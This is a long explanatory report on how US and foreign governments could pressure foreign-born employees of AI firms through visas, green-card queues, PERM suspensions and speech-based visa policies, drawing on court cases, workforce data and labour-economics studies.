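# Foreign Staff at AI Firms and State Pressure Through Immigration Status

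## Who works at AI firms and on what immigration status

AI companies in the United States recruit researchers and engineers from all over the world. Many are not US citizens, and some live in the country on permission that lasts a few years, depends on a job and needs official approval to renew. Two governments therefore have some power over them. The host government can withdraw their right to stay, and the home government, whose citizenship they hold, controls their passports and can often reach their relatives. The question is whether that power makes it easier for a state to coerce an AI firm.

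Suppose an engineer from India works for an AI firm in San Francisco on a temporary visa. She must approve the safety test results for each model before the firm releases it. She also has access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A US official could threaten her visa renewal unless she approves a release she would otherwise hold back. Or someone from her home government could ask for a copy of the weights and hint that her brother might lose his business licence if she refuses. In either case, a state would gain some control over the firm's model without the firm knowing.

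The engineer is hypothetical, but at least one firm has told investors about a risk of this kind. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Rahman (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the company said its positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

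Coercion is a threat of harm tied to a demand. A state can usefully coerce a firm's employee only if four conditions are met. The employee must value something, such as a home in California, a career or a parent's safety. The state must be able to take that thing away. It must make a demand, openly or by a hint the employee understands. And the employee must have something the state can use, such as a say over a release, a password or knowledge of an unpublished method. A recruiter may hold the same visa as an engineer at the same firm and fear losing it just as much, but a state gains little by threatening him.

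Harm that comes without a demand is a different problem. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a $100,000 fee that the Trump administration placed on certain petitions for skilled workers in September 2025, and that court orders now block. The fee applies to employers generally, and it raises the cost of hiring abroad without requiring any firm to change what it does. Visa actions aimed at one company are closer to making a demand. If officials refuse renewals to punish a company for something it has already said, they have demanded nothing, but the colleagues of the people refused may well infer a demand.

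Bribery works by offering a gain, and a person who turns down a bribe is no worse off. Immigration delays blur the difference between a bribe and a threat. An official who offers to speed up an application that would have taken five years anyway is offering a bribe, but if he has been holding the application back, offering to release it is a threat, because the applicant could already expect a decision. Some people pass on secrets without either, out of loyalty to a country or a cause. A green card would protect the engineer from threats to her visa, but it would not stop a colleague from passing on secrets for money or out of conviction.

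### The US ladder of statuses

A visa is a document for entering the United States, while status is the permission to stay and work once inside. Foreign AI staff often pass through several statuses on the way to citizenship. *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector* (Arnold, Heston and colleagues, 2019) describes the main ones.

| Status | Who it is for | How long it lasts | Tie to the employer |
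|---|---|---|---|
| Optional Practical Training (student work permission) | Students and recent graduates of US universities | One year, or up to three in science and technology | Work must fit the field of study; the holder can change jobs |
| H-1B | Workers in specialised jobs | Three years, renewable once, then yearly extensions for people in the green-card queue | An employer must offer the job and file the petition |
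| L-1 | Staff whom a multinational moves to its US offices | Up to five years for specialists, seven for managers | Only that multinational |
| O-1 | People of "extraordinary ability" | Three years or more | A US employer or agent files the petition |
| Permanent residence (green card) | Employees of US firms and some people of extraordinary ability | Indefinite | Usually sponsorship until the card arrives, none afterwards |
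| Citizenship | Permanent residents who naturalise | Permanent | None |

Getting H-1B status depends partly on a lottery. Congress allows 85,000 new H-1B workers a year, and applications far exceed the places, though universities and some other employers are exempt from the limit. Arnold and colleagues reported that one large technology employer typically won places for only 50 to 60 percent of the people it entered. In late 2018 the chipmaker Intel was relying on student work permission to keep more than a thousand employees who were not selected in that year's lottery.

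An H-1B worker can move to another firm only if that firm files its own petition. A worker who loses the job has up to 60 days to find such a firm, change status or leave the country, and Rahman notes that the administration has proposed ending this grace period. Sixty days is not long to find a specialised job, which makes dismissal much more frightening for an H-1B worker with children in school than for a citizen colleague.

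The O-1 has no annual limit, so a leading researcher can use it to avoid the H-1B lottery. But spouses of O-1 holders are not permitted to work, which can leave a household dependent on one job. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), a list of proposed reforms from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that H-1B and O-1 holders who go abroad and need a new visa to return may wait months for it. A consular officer can therefore decide when, or whether, an engineer who visits a sick parent abroad returns to work.

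A green card holder can resign, start a company or spend a year out of work without losing the right to stay. The government can still revoke permanent residence on certain legal grounds, but nearly all of these stop applying once the holder becomes a citizen.

How soon a worker gets a green card depends heavily on their country of birth. The Immigration and Nationality Act limits almost every country to about 7 percent of the year's employment and family preference cards, regardless of demand. India and China supply far more skilled applicants than this ceiling admits, while applicants born in countries such as Norway are hardly affected. Kraus (2025) points out in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that even Indian and Chinese buyers of the administration's proposed "Gold Card", a $1 million route to residence, might wait for years.

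*Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that a Chinese AI professional waited about four years for a green card in the category for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. Indian applicants in the same category whose cases came up in November 2010 had waited at least four years, and those whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least 11. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, projected a wait of 54 years for Indians who joined the two main employment queues in 2018.

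H-1B workers can change jobs while they wait, so CSET's claim that applicants cannot switch jobs or accept promotion is too strong. But a new employer often has to begin the sponsorship paperwork again, and many people stay put to avoid the risk. Staff at the best-known laboratories face the same problems. Kraus quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote of "visa horror stories" in 2025, after a colleague had struggled to get a green card. An Indian engineer can easily spend a decade or more on renewals, each requiring a new decision by the host government, while a British colleague who joined the firm on the same day may have a green card for most of that time.

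### What the workforce figures measure

No AI laboratory publishes a breakdown of its staff by nationality and immigration status. Outsiders have mostly counted places of birth and study, and people often mistake the results for counts of foreigners on visas.

The most frequently cited figure of this kind is CSET's finding that 70 percent of leading US AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET took the 100 researchers at US institutions with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two. These overlapping lists contain 217 people. At least 152 of them came from abroad or had studied there, and the most common origins were China (50) and India (14). The category would include an American with an Oxford doctorate, and CSET makes no claim about anyone's legal status. Most of the 217 were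 late in their careers or retired, about three-quarters had worked mainly at universities, and the foreign-born among them had probably arrived before 2010. Many are likely to be citizens by now. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how many engineers could lose a visa next year, though it is good evidence of how much US AI research owes to immigration.

A second set of figures comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo ran until it closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compares researchers who had papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with their 2019 counterparts. Among those at US institutions, the share with American or Chinese first degrees rose from 58 percent in 2019 to 75 percent in 2022. Those with Chinese first degrees made up 27 percent in 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have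 Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which uses the original data. Their share was 38 percent in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

The tracker does not record citizenship or visas. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that the team drew 186 papers at random, looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites, and noted where each had studied and now worked. The team used the country of the first degree as the country of origin, which Sheehan and Zhuang call a "rough proxy". In an earlier count, MacroPolo (2023) identified 32 Chinese contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, nearly a fifth of the core team, partly from Chinese media reports. Only 11 of them had taken a first degree in China. The tracker's method would have classed the other 21 as American because they had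 taken theirs in the United States.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), the most recent edition, covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. Of these, 57 percent had Chinese first degrees and 13 percent American ones, and 34 percent worked in the United States. Within the US-based group, the Chinese-educated share had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022, which would put it at about 42 percent. The Economist sampled almost 4,000 authors from the same conference and put that share at roughly 35 percent, level with the American-educated share. Samples of this size should not differ so much by chance, so the two teams probably classified some authors differently. The evidence supports only a range, between a third and a little over two-fifths. That range describes people who publish, many of them at universities, and may not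 hold for staff at the leading laboratories, who publish less and less of their work.

Few counts exist for individual laboratories, and they are hard to compare. Meta named 11 researchers when it unveiled its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All were immigrants and seven were natives of China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Meta's list was a hand-picked group of star researchers, whereas the GPT-5 credits include marketing and design staff.

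Visa records give more direct evidence of immigration status. Rahman found in data from US Citizenship and Immigration Services that Anthropic had 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries in fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Some of those people will since have left the company or obtained green cards, and the figure omits everyone on an O-1, on student work permission or on any other visa. The number of Anthropic staff on temporary status today could therefore be higher or lower than 219, and the figure doesn't show their nationalities. It does show that the company has used the H-1B for more than a handful of exceptional hires.

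University enrolments suggest that temporary status is common among junior researchers generally. According to Arnold and colleagues, 62 percent of PhD students in computer science and related fields at US universities in 2017 were non-residents for immigration purposes, mostly on student visas. Laboratories hire new graduates of these programmes into junior posts.

### Nationality and status

Figures on where people earned their first degrees are evidence about nationality, and H-1B approvals are evidence about immigration status. Nationality determines which home government has leverage over a person, and immigration status determines how much leverage the host government has.

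A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai has no US visa to lose, so US officials cannot threaten to refuse her a renewal. China no longer controls her passport, but its officials can still put pressure on her parents. A Canadian colleague on an H-1B could have to leave the US within months if his renewal were refused, but nobody expects the Canadian government to pressure his relatives. An Indian engineer is exposed to US pressure for longer than either of them because of the green card queue. How exposed she is to pressure from India depends on what the Indian government wants and how far it would go to get it.

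Passports are an imperfect guide even to this. The per-country limit on green cards is based on country of birth, so a Canadian citizen born in Hyderabad generally waits in the Indian queue, and she may also have family in India. Some home governments also claim a legal right to their citizens' help, as China does in its intelligence law, but such a law has little force against someone living abroad unless the state can reach something she values.

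Unlike origin, immigration status can also change over time. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, including 41 at companies. Chinese applicants wait about four years for a green card, so many of the 41 probably no longer have temporary status, and the US government has therefore lost most of its leverage over them. The Chinese authorities can still put pressure on any parents they have in China as easily as in 2019.

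## What a host government can do to a foreign worker's status

US officials can act against a foreign employee directly, by refusing, delaying or cancelling her permission to stay, or they can act against her employer, which files most of the petitions its foreign staff depend on. An official who wanted one password from the engineer in San Francisco would use the direct powers, because they are quick and judges rarely question them. He could do more to change the whole firm's behavior by freezing its green-card applications.

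### Powers over the individual

| Power | Who decides | Legal ground | Speed | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a visa | A consular officer abroad | Any bar on entry, or a failure to prove eligibility | At the interview, or after months of extra checks | Almost nothing |
| Revoking a visa | The Secretary of State or a consular officer | Discretion | Immediate | Nothing, unless the revocation is the only ground for deporting the holder |
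| Deporting on foreign-policy grounds | The Secretary of State, then an immigration judge | Serious harm to US foreign policy | Arrest at once, then months or years of hearings | Legal questions, usually only after the immigration courts finish |
| Denying a green card inside the US | US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) | Ineligibility, or discretion | Months or years | Some legal errors, but not the facts or the use of discretion |
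| Refusing to extend H-1B status | USCIS | Failure to meet the requirements | Weeks, if the employer pays for fast handling | Whether the decision was lawful and reasonable |

Courts leave visa refusals almost entirely to consular officers. A foreigner outside the country has no constitutional right to enter it, so only an American whose own rights are at stake can sue, and such suits rarely succeed. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court asked only whether officials had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, and it did not weigh that reason against the professors' right to hear him. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), the Court held that a US citizen has no constitutional right to have her husband admitted, so she could not contest the refusal of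 his visa. An AI firm would probably also fail if it sued because its engineer was refused a visa to return from a family visit to Hyderabad.

The government can cancel a visa as easily as it can refuse one. An engineer in California can normally keep working after her visa is cancelled, because her status is separate from her visa, but she cannot return if she leaves. The government can also use the revocation as a reason to deport her. In January 2026 the State Department announced that it had revoked more than 100,000 visas since President Trump returned to office. About 2,500 belonged to specialised workers who, according to the department, had come to the attention of the police.

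The Secretary of State can declare a foreigner, including a green card holder, deportable if he has reasonable ground to believe that the person's presence or activities would have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". Congress barred him from doing so based only on the person's lawful beliefs, statements or associations, but he can override that safeguard by personally finding that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake.

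Secretary of State Marco Rubio used this ground in March 2025 against Mahmoud Khalil, a green card holder who had helped lead pro-Palestinian protests at Columbia University. Immigration officers detained Khalil for 104 days, until a federal judge in New Jersey ordered his release. The judge thought the ground was probably unconstitutional as applied to Khalil. In January 2026 an appeals court ruled that the judge lacked jurisdiction because Khalil had to take his claims through the immigration courts first. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and, under a 1999 ruling by their appeals board, generally accept the Secretary's letter as sufficient proof. Even someone who eventually wins such a case may spend months in detention.

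The government can refuse a green card to an applicant who meets every requirement, because the law leaves the final decision to its discretion. Since August 2025 USCIS has told its officers to count "anti-American" views heavily against applicants. Courts can do little about a bad decision. In *Patel v. Garland* (2022), an immigration judge had refused a green card to a man who had wrongly ticked a box claiming citizenship on a driving licence form. The man said it was a mistake, but the judge did not believe him. The Supreme Court held that federal courts could not review the judge's finding, even if it was plainly wrong.

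Green card applicants who already live in the United States have usually completed the process there. In May 2026 the administration adopted a policy that they should apply from abroad instead. The policy has some legal support because approval inside the country is discretionary. Officials soon played the policy down, so engineers on work visas may not all have to leave to get a green card. Those who do leave apply to a consular officer, whose refusal is even harder to challenge than a refusal inside the country, and they wait for the decision away from their jobs.

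Routine renewals affect far more AI staff than deportation does. When the same employer asks to extend a worker's status on the same facts, a regulation currently requires USCIS to respect its earlier approval unless it finds a material error, a material change or damaging new information. On October 14, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed deleting that regulation (Chiappari, Massetti and McDermott, 2026, *DHS Proposes to End Deference to Prior Approvals*). Without that rule, an officer could refuse an engineer whom other officers had approved twice for the same job. Her employer could sue, but she would normally have to stop work in the meantime.

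The proposal to end the 60-day grace period, which Rahman reported, would make such a refusal or a dismissal still more dangerous. Officials may already shorten or cancel the period in an individual case. Like the proposal on renewals, this one would mean that workers could no longer count on something they can usually rely on now.

Officials can also leave an application undecided. In December 2025 USCIS stopped deciding applications from nationals of 19 countries, and it dropped the hold after litigation. A judge can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay but cannot order it to approve the application. An official who wants to pressure someone may prefer delay to refusal, because the applicant has no refusal to contest and still has something to lose.

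Officials can use these powers against a worker for her speech only if they know what she has said. Visa forms have asked for social media accounts since 2019. In December 2025 the State Department extended its review of applicants' online presence to H-1B workers and their families, and told them to make their profiles public. An engineer who criticises the administration online must now expect a consular officer to read her posts when she next applies for a visa.

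### Powers over the employer

President Trump based the $100,000 H-1B fee on his power to restrict the entry of foreigners. Employers pay it mainly for workers who must get a visa abroad. It does not apply to workers who extend their status, change employer or move from a student visa to an H-1B inside the country, as the law firm Masuda Funai explains in Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026).

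In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. India Currents' *Federal Judge Strikes Down $100,000 Fee On New H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that he found the administration had exceeded its authority and broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules. He considered the fee a tax that Congress had never authorised. The White House promised to appeal, and IANS's *White House Appeals H-1B $100K Fee Ruling* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman who said the president has "clear legal authority to restrict entry of any class of aliens". The administration could also cite another judge's earlier decision upholding the same policy.

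Trump renewed the restriction on September 18, 2026, in the White House proclamation *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). It runs until September 21, 2027, but a court order has stopped the government from applying it since July. Employers do not have to pay the charge for now, though a successful appeal could bring it back at short notice.

The $100,000 fee has probably affected outsourcing companies more than AI laboratories. The administration reported that large IT outsourcers entered 2,055 people in the latest H-1B lottery, down from 24,946. According to Legal 500, more than 700 petitions were approved after the employer had paid the fee. A laboratory that pays a researcher several million dollars can afford it. The exemptions give officials more leverage over such a firm than the fee itself does. The government can waive the fee if it decides that a worker's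 job serves the national interest, and the 2025 proclamation let the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt an entire company or industry. An official who wanted a favour from a company could offer it an exemption that its competitor did not have.

A second charge, of $103,265, is still a proposal. Under the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, employers would pay it with every petition that counts towards the annual H-1B limit, on top of all other fees. Most universities and many nonprofits would not pay. Unlike the $100,000 fee, it would cover foreign graduates already in the country, who fill many of the laboratories' junior posts.

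The department seems to have learned from Judge Sorokin's ruling, in which he faulted the administration for skipping public rulemaking and acting without Congress. This time the department invited public comments and relied on a section of the Immigration and Nationality Act that lets it recover the cost of its immigration services. Opponents can still argue that the section does not authorize a charge meant to help fund four departments. Either way, the proposed charge is the same for every firm and is not tied to any demand.

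Officials have more choice over whom to audit. In September 2025 the Labor Department launched Project Firewall, a campaign to investigate employers of H-1B workers. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Threatens H-1B Ban for Rule-Breaking Businesses* (2025) named Amazon, Microsoft, Walmart and Meta among the companies likely to face new investigations. Firms that break the rules risk fines and a ban from the programme, and an audit can take up months of a firm's time even if it finds no violations. A year later Trump ordered closer scrutiny of employers accused of laying off Americans while using the H-1B, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

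The US government has already used its strongest power over employers against Microsoft. Most employers can sponsor a worker for a green card only after the Labor Department certifies that no qualified American is available for the job, a process called permanent labour certification, or PERM. On October 8, 2026, the department suspended Microsoft, Adobe and six IT services firms, including Infosys and Cognizant, from the programme. The Korea Times' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026) reported Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling as saying that the department would neither accept new applications from them nor process pending ones.

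Officials alleged fraud, which the department does not have to prove before it suspends an employer's applications. According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, the department may suspend them as soon as it refers possible fraud to investigators or learns that another agency is investigating. It must normally notify the employer in writing, but it need not hold a hearing first. A suspension initially lasts up to 180 days, and the department can extend it until the investigation and any court case are over.

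A formal ban, by contrast, requires a finding of wrongdoing and a detailed explanation. It can last no more than three years, and an employer can keep it from taking effect by appealing in time. A long investigation could therefore shut a firm out for as long as a ban would, with far fewer protections. The power to suspend already appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), so earlier administrations had it too.

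The department had used it five months earlier against Cloudera, a data software company. The Justice Department sued Cloudera in April 2026, alleging that the company set up a recruitment process that did not work, so qualified Americans could not apply, and then certified that none were available. Two weeks later the Labor Department suspended Cloudera's applications for 180 days. *US departments of Labor, Justice announce enforcement actions against Cloudera Inc* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026) promised the same for any employer under investigation for possible fraud in the programme.

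With Microsoft, officials went beyond alleging fraud. Vice President JD Vance claimed that the company had replaced the 6,000 workers it laid off in 2025 with H-1B holders. Haddad (2026), in *U.S. suspends Microsoft, Adobe from green card labor program*, quoted him as saying that Microsoft would stay suspended from the programme until it proved it would "get serious" about favouring Americans in its hiring. Under the regulation, a suspension depends on an investigation, and reinstatement does not depend on whom the company hires, so the hiring condition was Vance's own.

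This is public coercion of a firm through its employees' immigration status, but it is weaker evidence that officials would use the same method to control AI models. PERM exists to protect American workers, so a demand to hire more of them is close to the programme's purpose, and regulators routinely press companies to follow the rules. A demand to release a model or drop a safety policy would have nothing to do with PERM, and a court would be more likely to reject it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. A firm that lost access to PERM after criticising the government could rely on that decision, but it would need evidence that its criticism was the reason. It might also have to persuade the judge that a temporary suspension is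 final enough to challenge.

How much the suspension hurts Microsoft depends on how many of its employees need PERM now. The company filed only 23 applications in the 11 months after its 2025 layoffs, according to *Microsoft filed just 23 employment-based green card applications in 11 months* (International Business Times, 2026), which used data from PERM Tracker. New filings had nearly stopped before the government intervened, so the immediate effect is mostly on people whose applications were already pending.

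For other employees, the damage would grow with time. A worker's place in the green card queue normally depends on when the department accepts her application, so an Indian engineer whose employer cannot file does not start her wait. She also normally needs an application on file for a year before she can extend her H-1B beyond six years. If she is in her fifth year and Microsoft cannot file, she must find another sponsor, qualify for another status or prepare to leave. This harm comes from Sonderling's refusal to accept new applications, which may exceed his powers because the regulation mentions only suspending their processing. The most eminent researchers can avoid the problem, since green cards for people of extraordinary ability do not require PERM.

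The administration has also proposed a rule that could stop employers from sponsoring workers for two years after certain layoffs, even if no fraud is suspected. International Business Times found that Microsoft disclosed layoffs in 86 percent of its applications decided in fiscal 2026, up from 79 percent the year before. Under such a rule, a firm that cut staff in one department could be unable to keep foreign researchers in another.

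### Visa decisions based on speech or work

In May 2025 Rubio announced that the State Department would refuse visas to foreigners responsible for "censoring" Americans, including foreign officials who press US platforms to remove posts. He based the policy on the foreign-policy ground for exclusion. He argued that visiting the United States is a privilege that people who undermine Americans' free speech should not enjoy.

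The department applied the policy in December 2025 to five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The others led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg. The government argued that all five had organised pressure on American companies to suppress American opinions. Rubio added that he was ready to lengthen the list if others did not change course, which made the bans a threat to everyone else in the field.

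Ahmed was the most exposed of the five because he lived in the United States, with a green card and an American wife and child. The others could lose only the ability to visit. Ahmed sued, and within days a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

None of the five worked for an AI company, but the policy soon reached ordinary technology workers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the State Department had told consular officers to check the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of H-1B applicants for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. Officers were to seek a refusal if they found an applicant had helped censor Americans. The department defended the policy by saying it did not want foreigners coming to the country to work as censors. AI laboratories employ people to decide what their models may output about elections,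 violence or medicine, and a hostile officer could describe that work as censorship. An engineer offered a transfer to such a team has a reason to turn it down, even if nobody has threatened her.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms and their effects on society, has sued over the policy. It argues that the government is punishing research and advocacy that the First Amendment protects, and that non-citizen members have become afraid to publish or travel. The coalition's position is stronger than a lone visa applicant's because it can assert the rights of people already in the country and challenge the policy as a whole. The government can answer that the Secretary of State has wide discretion over who enters, and *Mandel* supports that argument.

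In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association challenged the arrests and visa revocations of pro-Palestinian students and scholars. The government replied that it had no policy of deporting people for their opinions and was enforcing immigration law case by case. At the trial in July 2025, a Homeland Security official testified that his analysts had worked through a list of about 5,000 names, most from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 people.

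Judge William Young ruled for the associations in September 2025. He held that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens, and found that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had deliberately used their powers to frighten others into silence. The remedy he ordered in January 2026 was much narrower than his findings. It lets members of the two associations ask a court to presume that a harmful change to their immigration status was retaliation. A higher court could still overturn it, and an AI engineer who belongs to neither association would have to bring her own case.

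The ruling is good evidence that US officials have used immigration powers to punish and deter speech, but it concerns opinions about Israel and Gaza, not decisions inside a technology company. Anthropic has warned investors that its staff could face visa actions, but no court has found that this has happened at an AI firm.

An immigration refusal can hurt an AI company without being meant to pressure it. In April 2025 USCIS denied a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the United States for 12 years and had worked on GPT-4.5. Noam Brown, a colleague, announced the denial on social media, and TechCrunch and other outlets reported it. Chen planned to work from Vancouver for the time being. Colleagues at first blamed US immigration policy, but a paperwork problem later emerged as a possible explanation. Nobody has reported that an official asked Chen or OpenAI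 for anything. The case shows that a single immigration decision can stop a researcher from working on site, but it isn't evidence of coercion.

### Immigration help for informants

The closest precedent for pressuring one employee to hand over information comes from counter-terrorism. In 2006 the Wall Street Journal reported on Yassine Ouassif, a Moroccan green card holder in California. Border officers had taken his card, and he said an FBI agent then told him to become an informant or face deportation. BuzzFeed News reported in 2016 that FBI agents had approached other Muslim immigrants whose applications had stalled, offering help in exchange for informing and hinting at trouble if they refused.

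These accounts come mainly from the immigrants and their lawyers, and agents seldom put such offers in writing. But the accounts are similar, and a government programme creates the opportunity for such offers. Since 2008, USCIS has set aside applications that it links to possible national security concerns and consulted the FBI before deciding them. The American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California argued in 2013 that the resulting delays, which can last for years, gave agents a way to recruit informants.

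In a related case, Muhammad Tanvir and two other Muslim men said FBI agents had put or kept them on the No Fly List because they refused to inform on their communities. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020) the Supreme Court held unanimously that a law protecting religious freedom allowed them to seek damages from the agents personally. The men never proved their claims at trial. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the agents were immune because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

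US law allows the government to reward informants openly. Congress created the S visa, which can lead to a green card, for up to 250 foreigners a year who supply important information about crime or terrorism. A law enforcement agency must apply on the informant's behalf. The visa is simply a reward for someone who has no other route to residence, but not for someone whose existing application officials have been holding up.

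The Justice Department's guidelines on informants are meant to prevent private bargains. They bar FBI agents from promising anyone the right to enter or stay in the country, because that decision belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. An agent can still offer to support someone's case, and an engineer who has waited three years for a decision cannot easily tell whether the agent can speed it up or stop it.

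## How pressure on employees becomes pressure on the firm

Suppose an official tells an engineer that her green card will move faster if she helps him. She can do as he asks. She can refuse but become more cautious, no longer objecting to decisions, signing petitions or reporting wrongdoing. She can leave, and the firm loses whatever resistance she offered. Or she can tell her employer, which may change a decision in order to protect her.

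Nobody has documented a state changing an AI firm's decision through an employee's visa in any of these ways. The evidence comes from related situations in which employers had power over visa holders, immigration enforcement frightened other kinds of workers, or governments threatened technology staff with arrest.

### How easily visa holders can change jobs

An engineer who could find another visa sponsor within a week has less to fear from dismissal than one who could not. Economists have tried to measure visa holders' dependence on their employers by counting how often they change jobs.

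Hunt and Xie (2019), in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, used a national survey of US college graduates and found that workers on temporary visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar natives. But the visa holders' rate jumped when they became permanent residents, which suggests that many had delayed moving until they got a green card.

*The Missing Margin* (Wright 2026) puts the effect Hunt and Xie found at about 20 percent fewer job changes during a green card application. Wright matched LinkedIn career histories to visa records to study what happens after an employer files for PERM certification. From the filing until the government approves the employer's next petition, a worker who leaves has to start again with a new sponsor. Moves to other firms fell sharply after the filing. Promotions and other moves within the firm fell by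 58 to 65 percent, while natives showed no comparable change.

Wright argues that employers offer fewer promotions to people who cannot credibly threaten to leave. Part of the fall in promotions may instead occur because a PERM application describes a particular job, and a promotion can force the employer to file again. His estimate also rests on the 8 to 9 percent of H-1B workers in his data whom he could observe both before and after the filing. But he cites supporting evidence from Canada, where Kroft and colleagues found that gaining permanent residence raised the rate of job switching by 21.7 percentage points and earnings by 5.7 percent.

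Think tanks that disagree about the H-1B visa cite compatible figures on how often its holders change jobs. American Compass, a conservative think tank critical of the programme, cites an estimate by the economist George Borjas that 9.4 percent of H-1B workers change jobs each year, while 20 to 25 percent of comparable Americans leave theirs. The Cato Institute, which rejects the claim that the visa amounts to indentured servitude, counts almost 1 million job changes by H-1B workers between 2005 and 2023. That is about 53,000 a year, or roughly 9 percent of the 580,000 or so people who held the status in 2019, according to a government estimate. The comparison with Americans is less reliable, because the range for Americans seems to include people who left a job for any reason. Hunt and Xie found little difference when they compared only voluntary moves by similar people.

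Pay is weaker evidence of dependence. *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas 2026) linked employers' visa petitions to census survey data and estimated that H-1B workers earn 15 percent less than comparable natives. Written critiques of the paper include *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs* (Clemens 2026). In *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available* (2026), Borjas adjusted earnings for inflation differently, among other changes, and estimated the gap at 15.5 percent.

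Even if researchers agreed on the size of the pay gap, they could not tell from it how much came from workers' fear of losing their status. Townsend and Allan (2024) studied migrants in New Zealand whose visas let them work only for firms that could not find New Zealanders. Those who won unrestricted residence in a lottery changed jobs more often but earned no more. When the government loosened the rules for every migrant in an occupation, both job changes and pay typically rose. This is probably because each firm pays migrants and residents the same wage for the same work, so freeing one worker from the restrictions does not change that wage. Comparing visa holders with their colleagues could therefore miss an effect that held down everyone's pay.

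All these studies measure employers' power over workers. A worker who dislikes one firm can look for another, but no other firm can protect her from an official who refuses to renew her immigration status. Employers' power still matters to a state that has already won over a firm's managers. If executives agree to a government request that some staff object to, the staff who most fear dismissal are probably the least likely to resist.

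### Compliance, silence and resignation

The best evidence that visa dependence changes what people do at work comes from accounting. *Does U.S. Immigration Policy Facilitate Financial Misconduct?* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies find it easier to misreport their finances when their accountants are on H-1B visas. An accountant who could lose her right to stay in the country along with her job has more reason to follow an improper instruction and not to report it.

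Dai and colleagues used a change in the law as a natural experiment. In fiscal year 2004 the annual limit on new H-1B workers fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which made it much harder to hire accountants on the visa. Accounting irregularities then fell by 2.3 percentage points at companies that had relied on it for accounting jobs. The decline was larger where H-1B employees had more influence over the accounts and where they had fewer other job opportunities. The researchers also found supporting evidence in the H-1B lotteries. Chance decides which petitions win, so differences between winners and losers are unlikely to reflect how honest the companies already were.

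Obedience and silence would both produce this pattern, and the number of irregularities doesn't show which one did. The pressure also came from bosses, who knew what each accountant did and could dismiss her the same day. A consular officer has neither that knowledge nor that power. He would have to learn that a particular engineer approves safety tests, and then make her understand what he wanted. The accounting evidence therefore supports claims about pressure from AI firms' own managers more strongly than claims about pressure from governments.

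Immigration enforcement by the state itself can also silence workers. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) studies Secure Communities, a programme that checked the immigration status of people arrested by local police. Counties joined at different times, so the economists could compare workplaces before and after their county joined. At workplaces with Hispanic workers, complaints to government safety regulators fell substantially and injuries rose. The most likely explanation is that employers put less effort into safety once they expected fewer complaints.

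In an earlier draft, Grittner and Johnson showed why a regulator could miss this. More dangerous workplaces generally produce more complaints, but the relationship reversed where Hispanic workers made up a larger share of the staff. A regulator that waits for complaints would therefore inspect the wrong places. Few of these workers were software engineers on professional visas, and many probably feared deportation for themselves or a relative. An AI researcher, by contrast, has a lawyer, savings and other employers who want to hire her. But the finding does show that a government can reduce complaints without threatening anyone for complaining, since Secure Communities had nothing to do with workplace safety.

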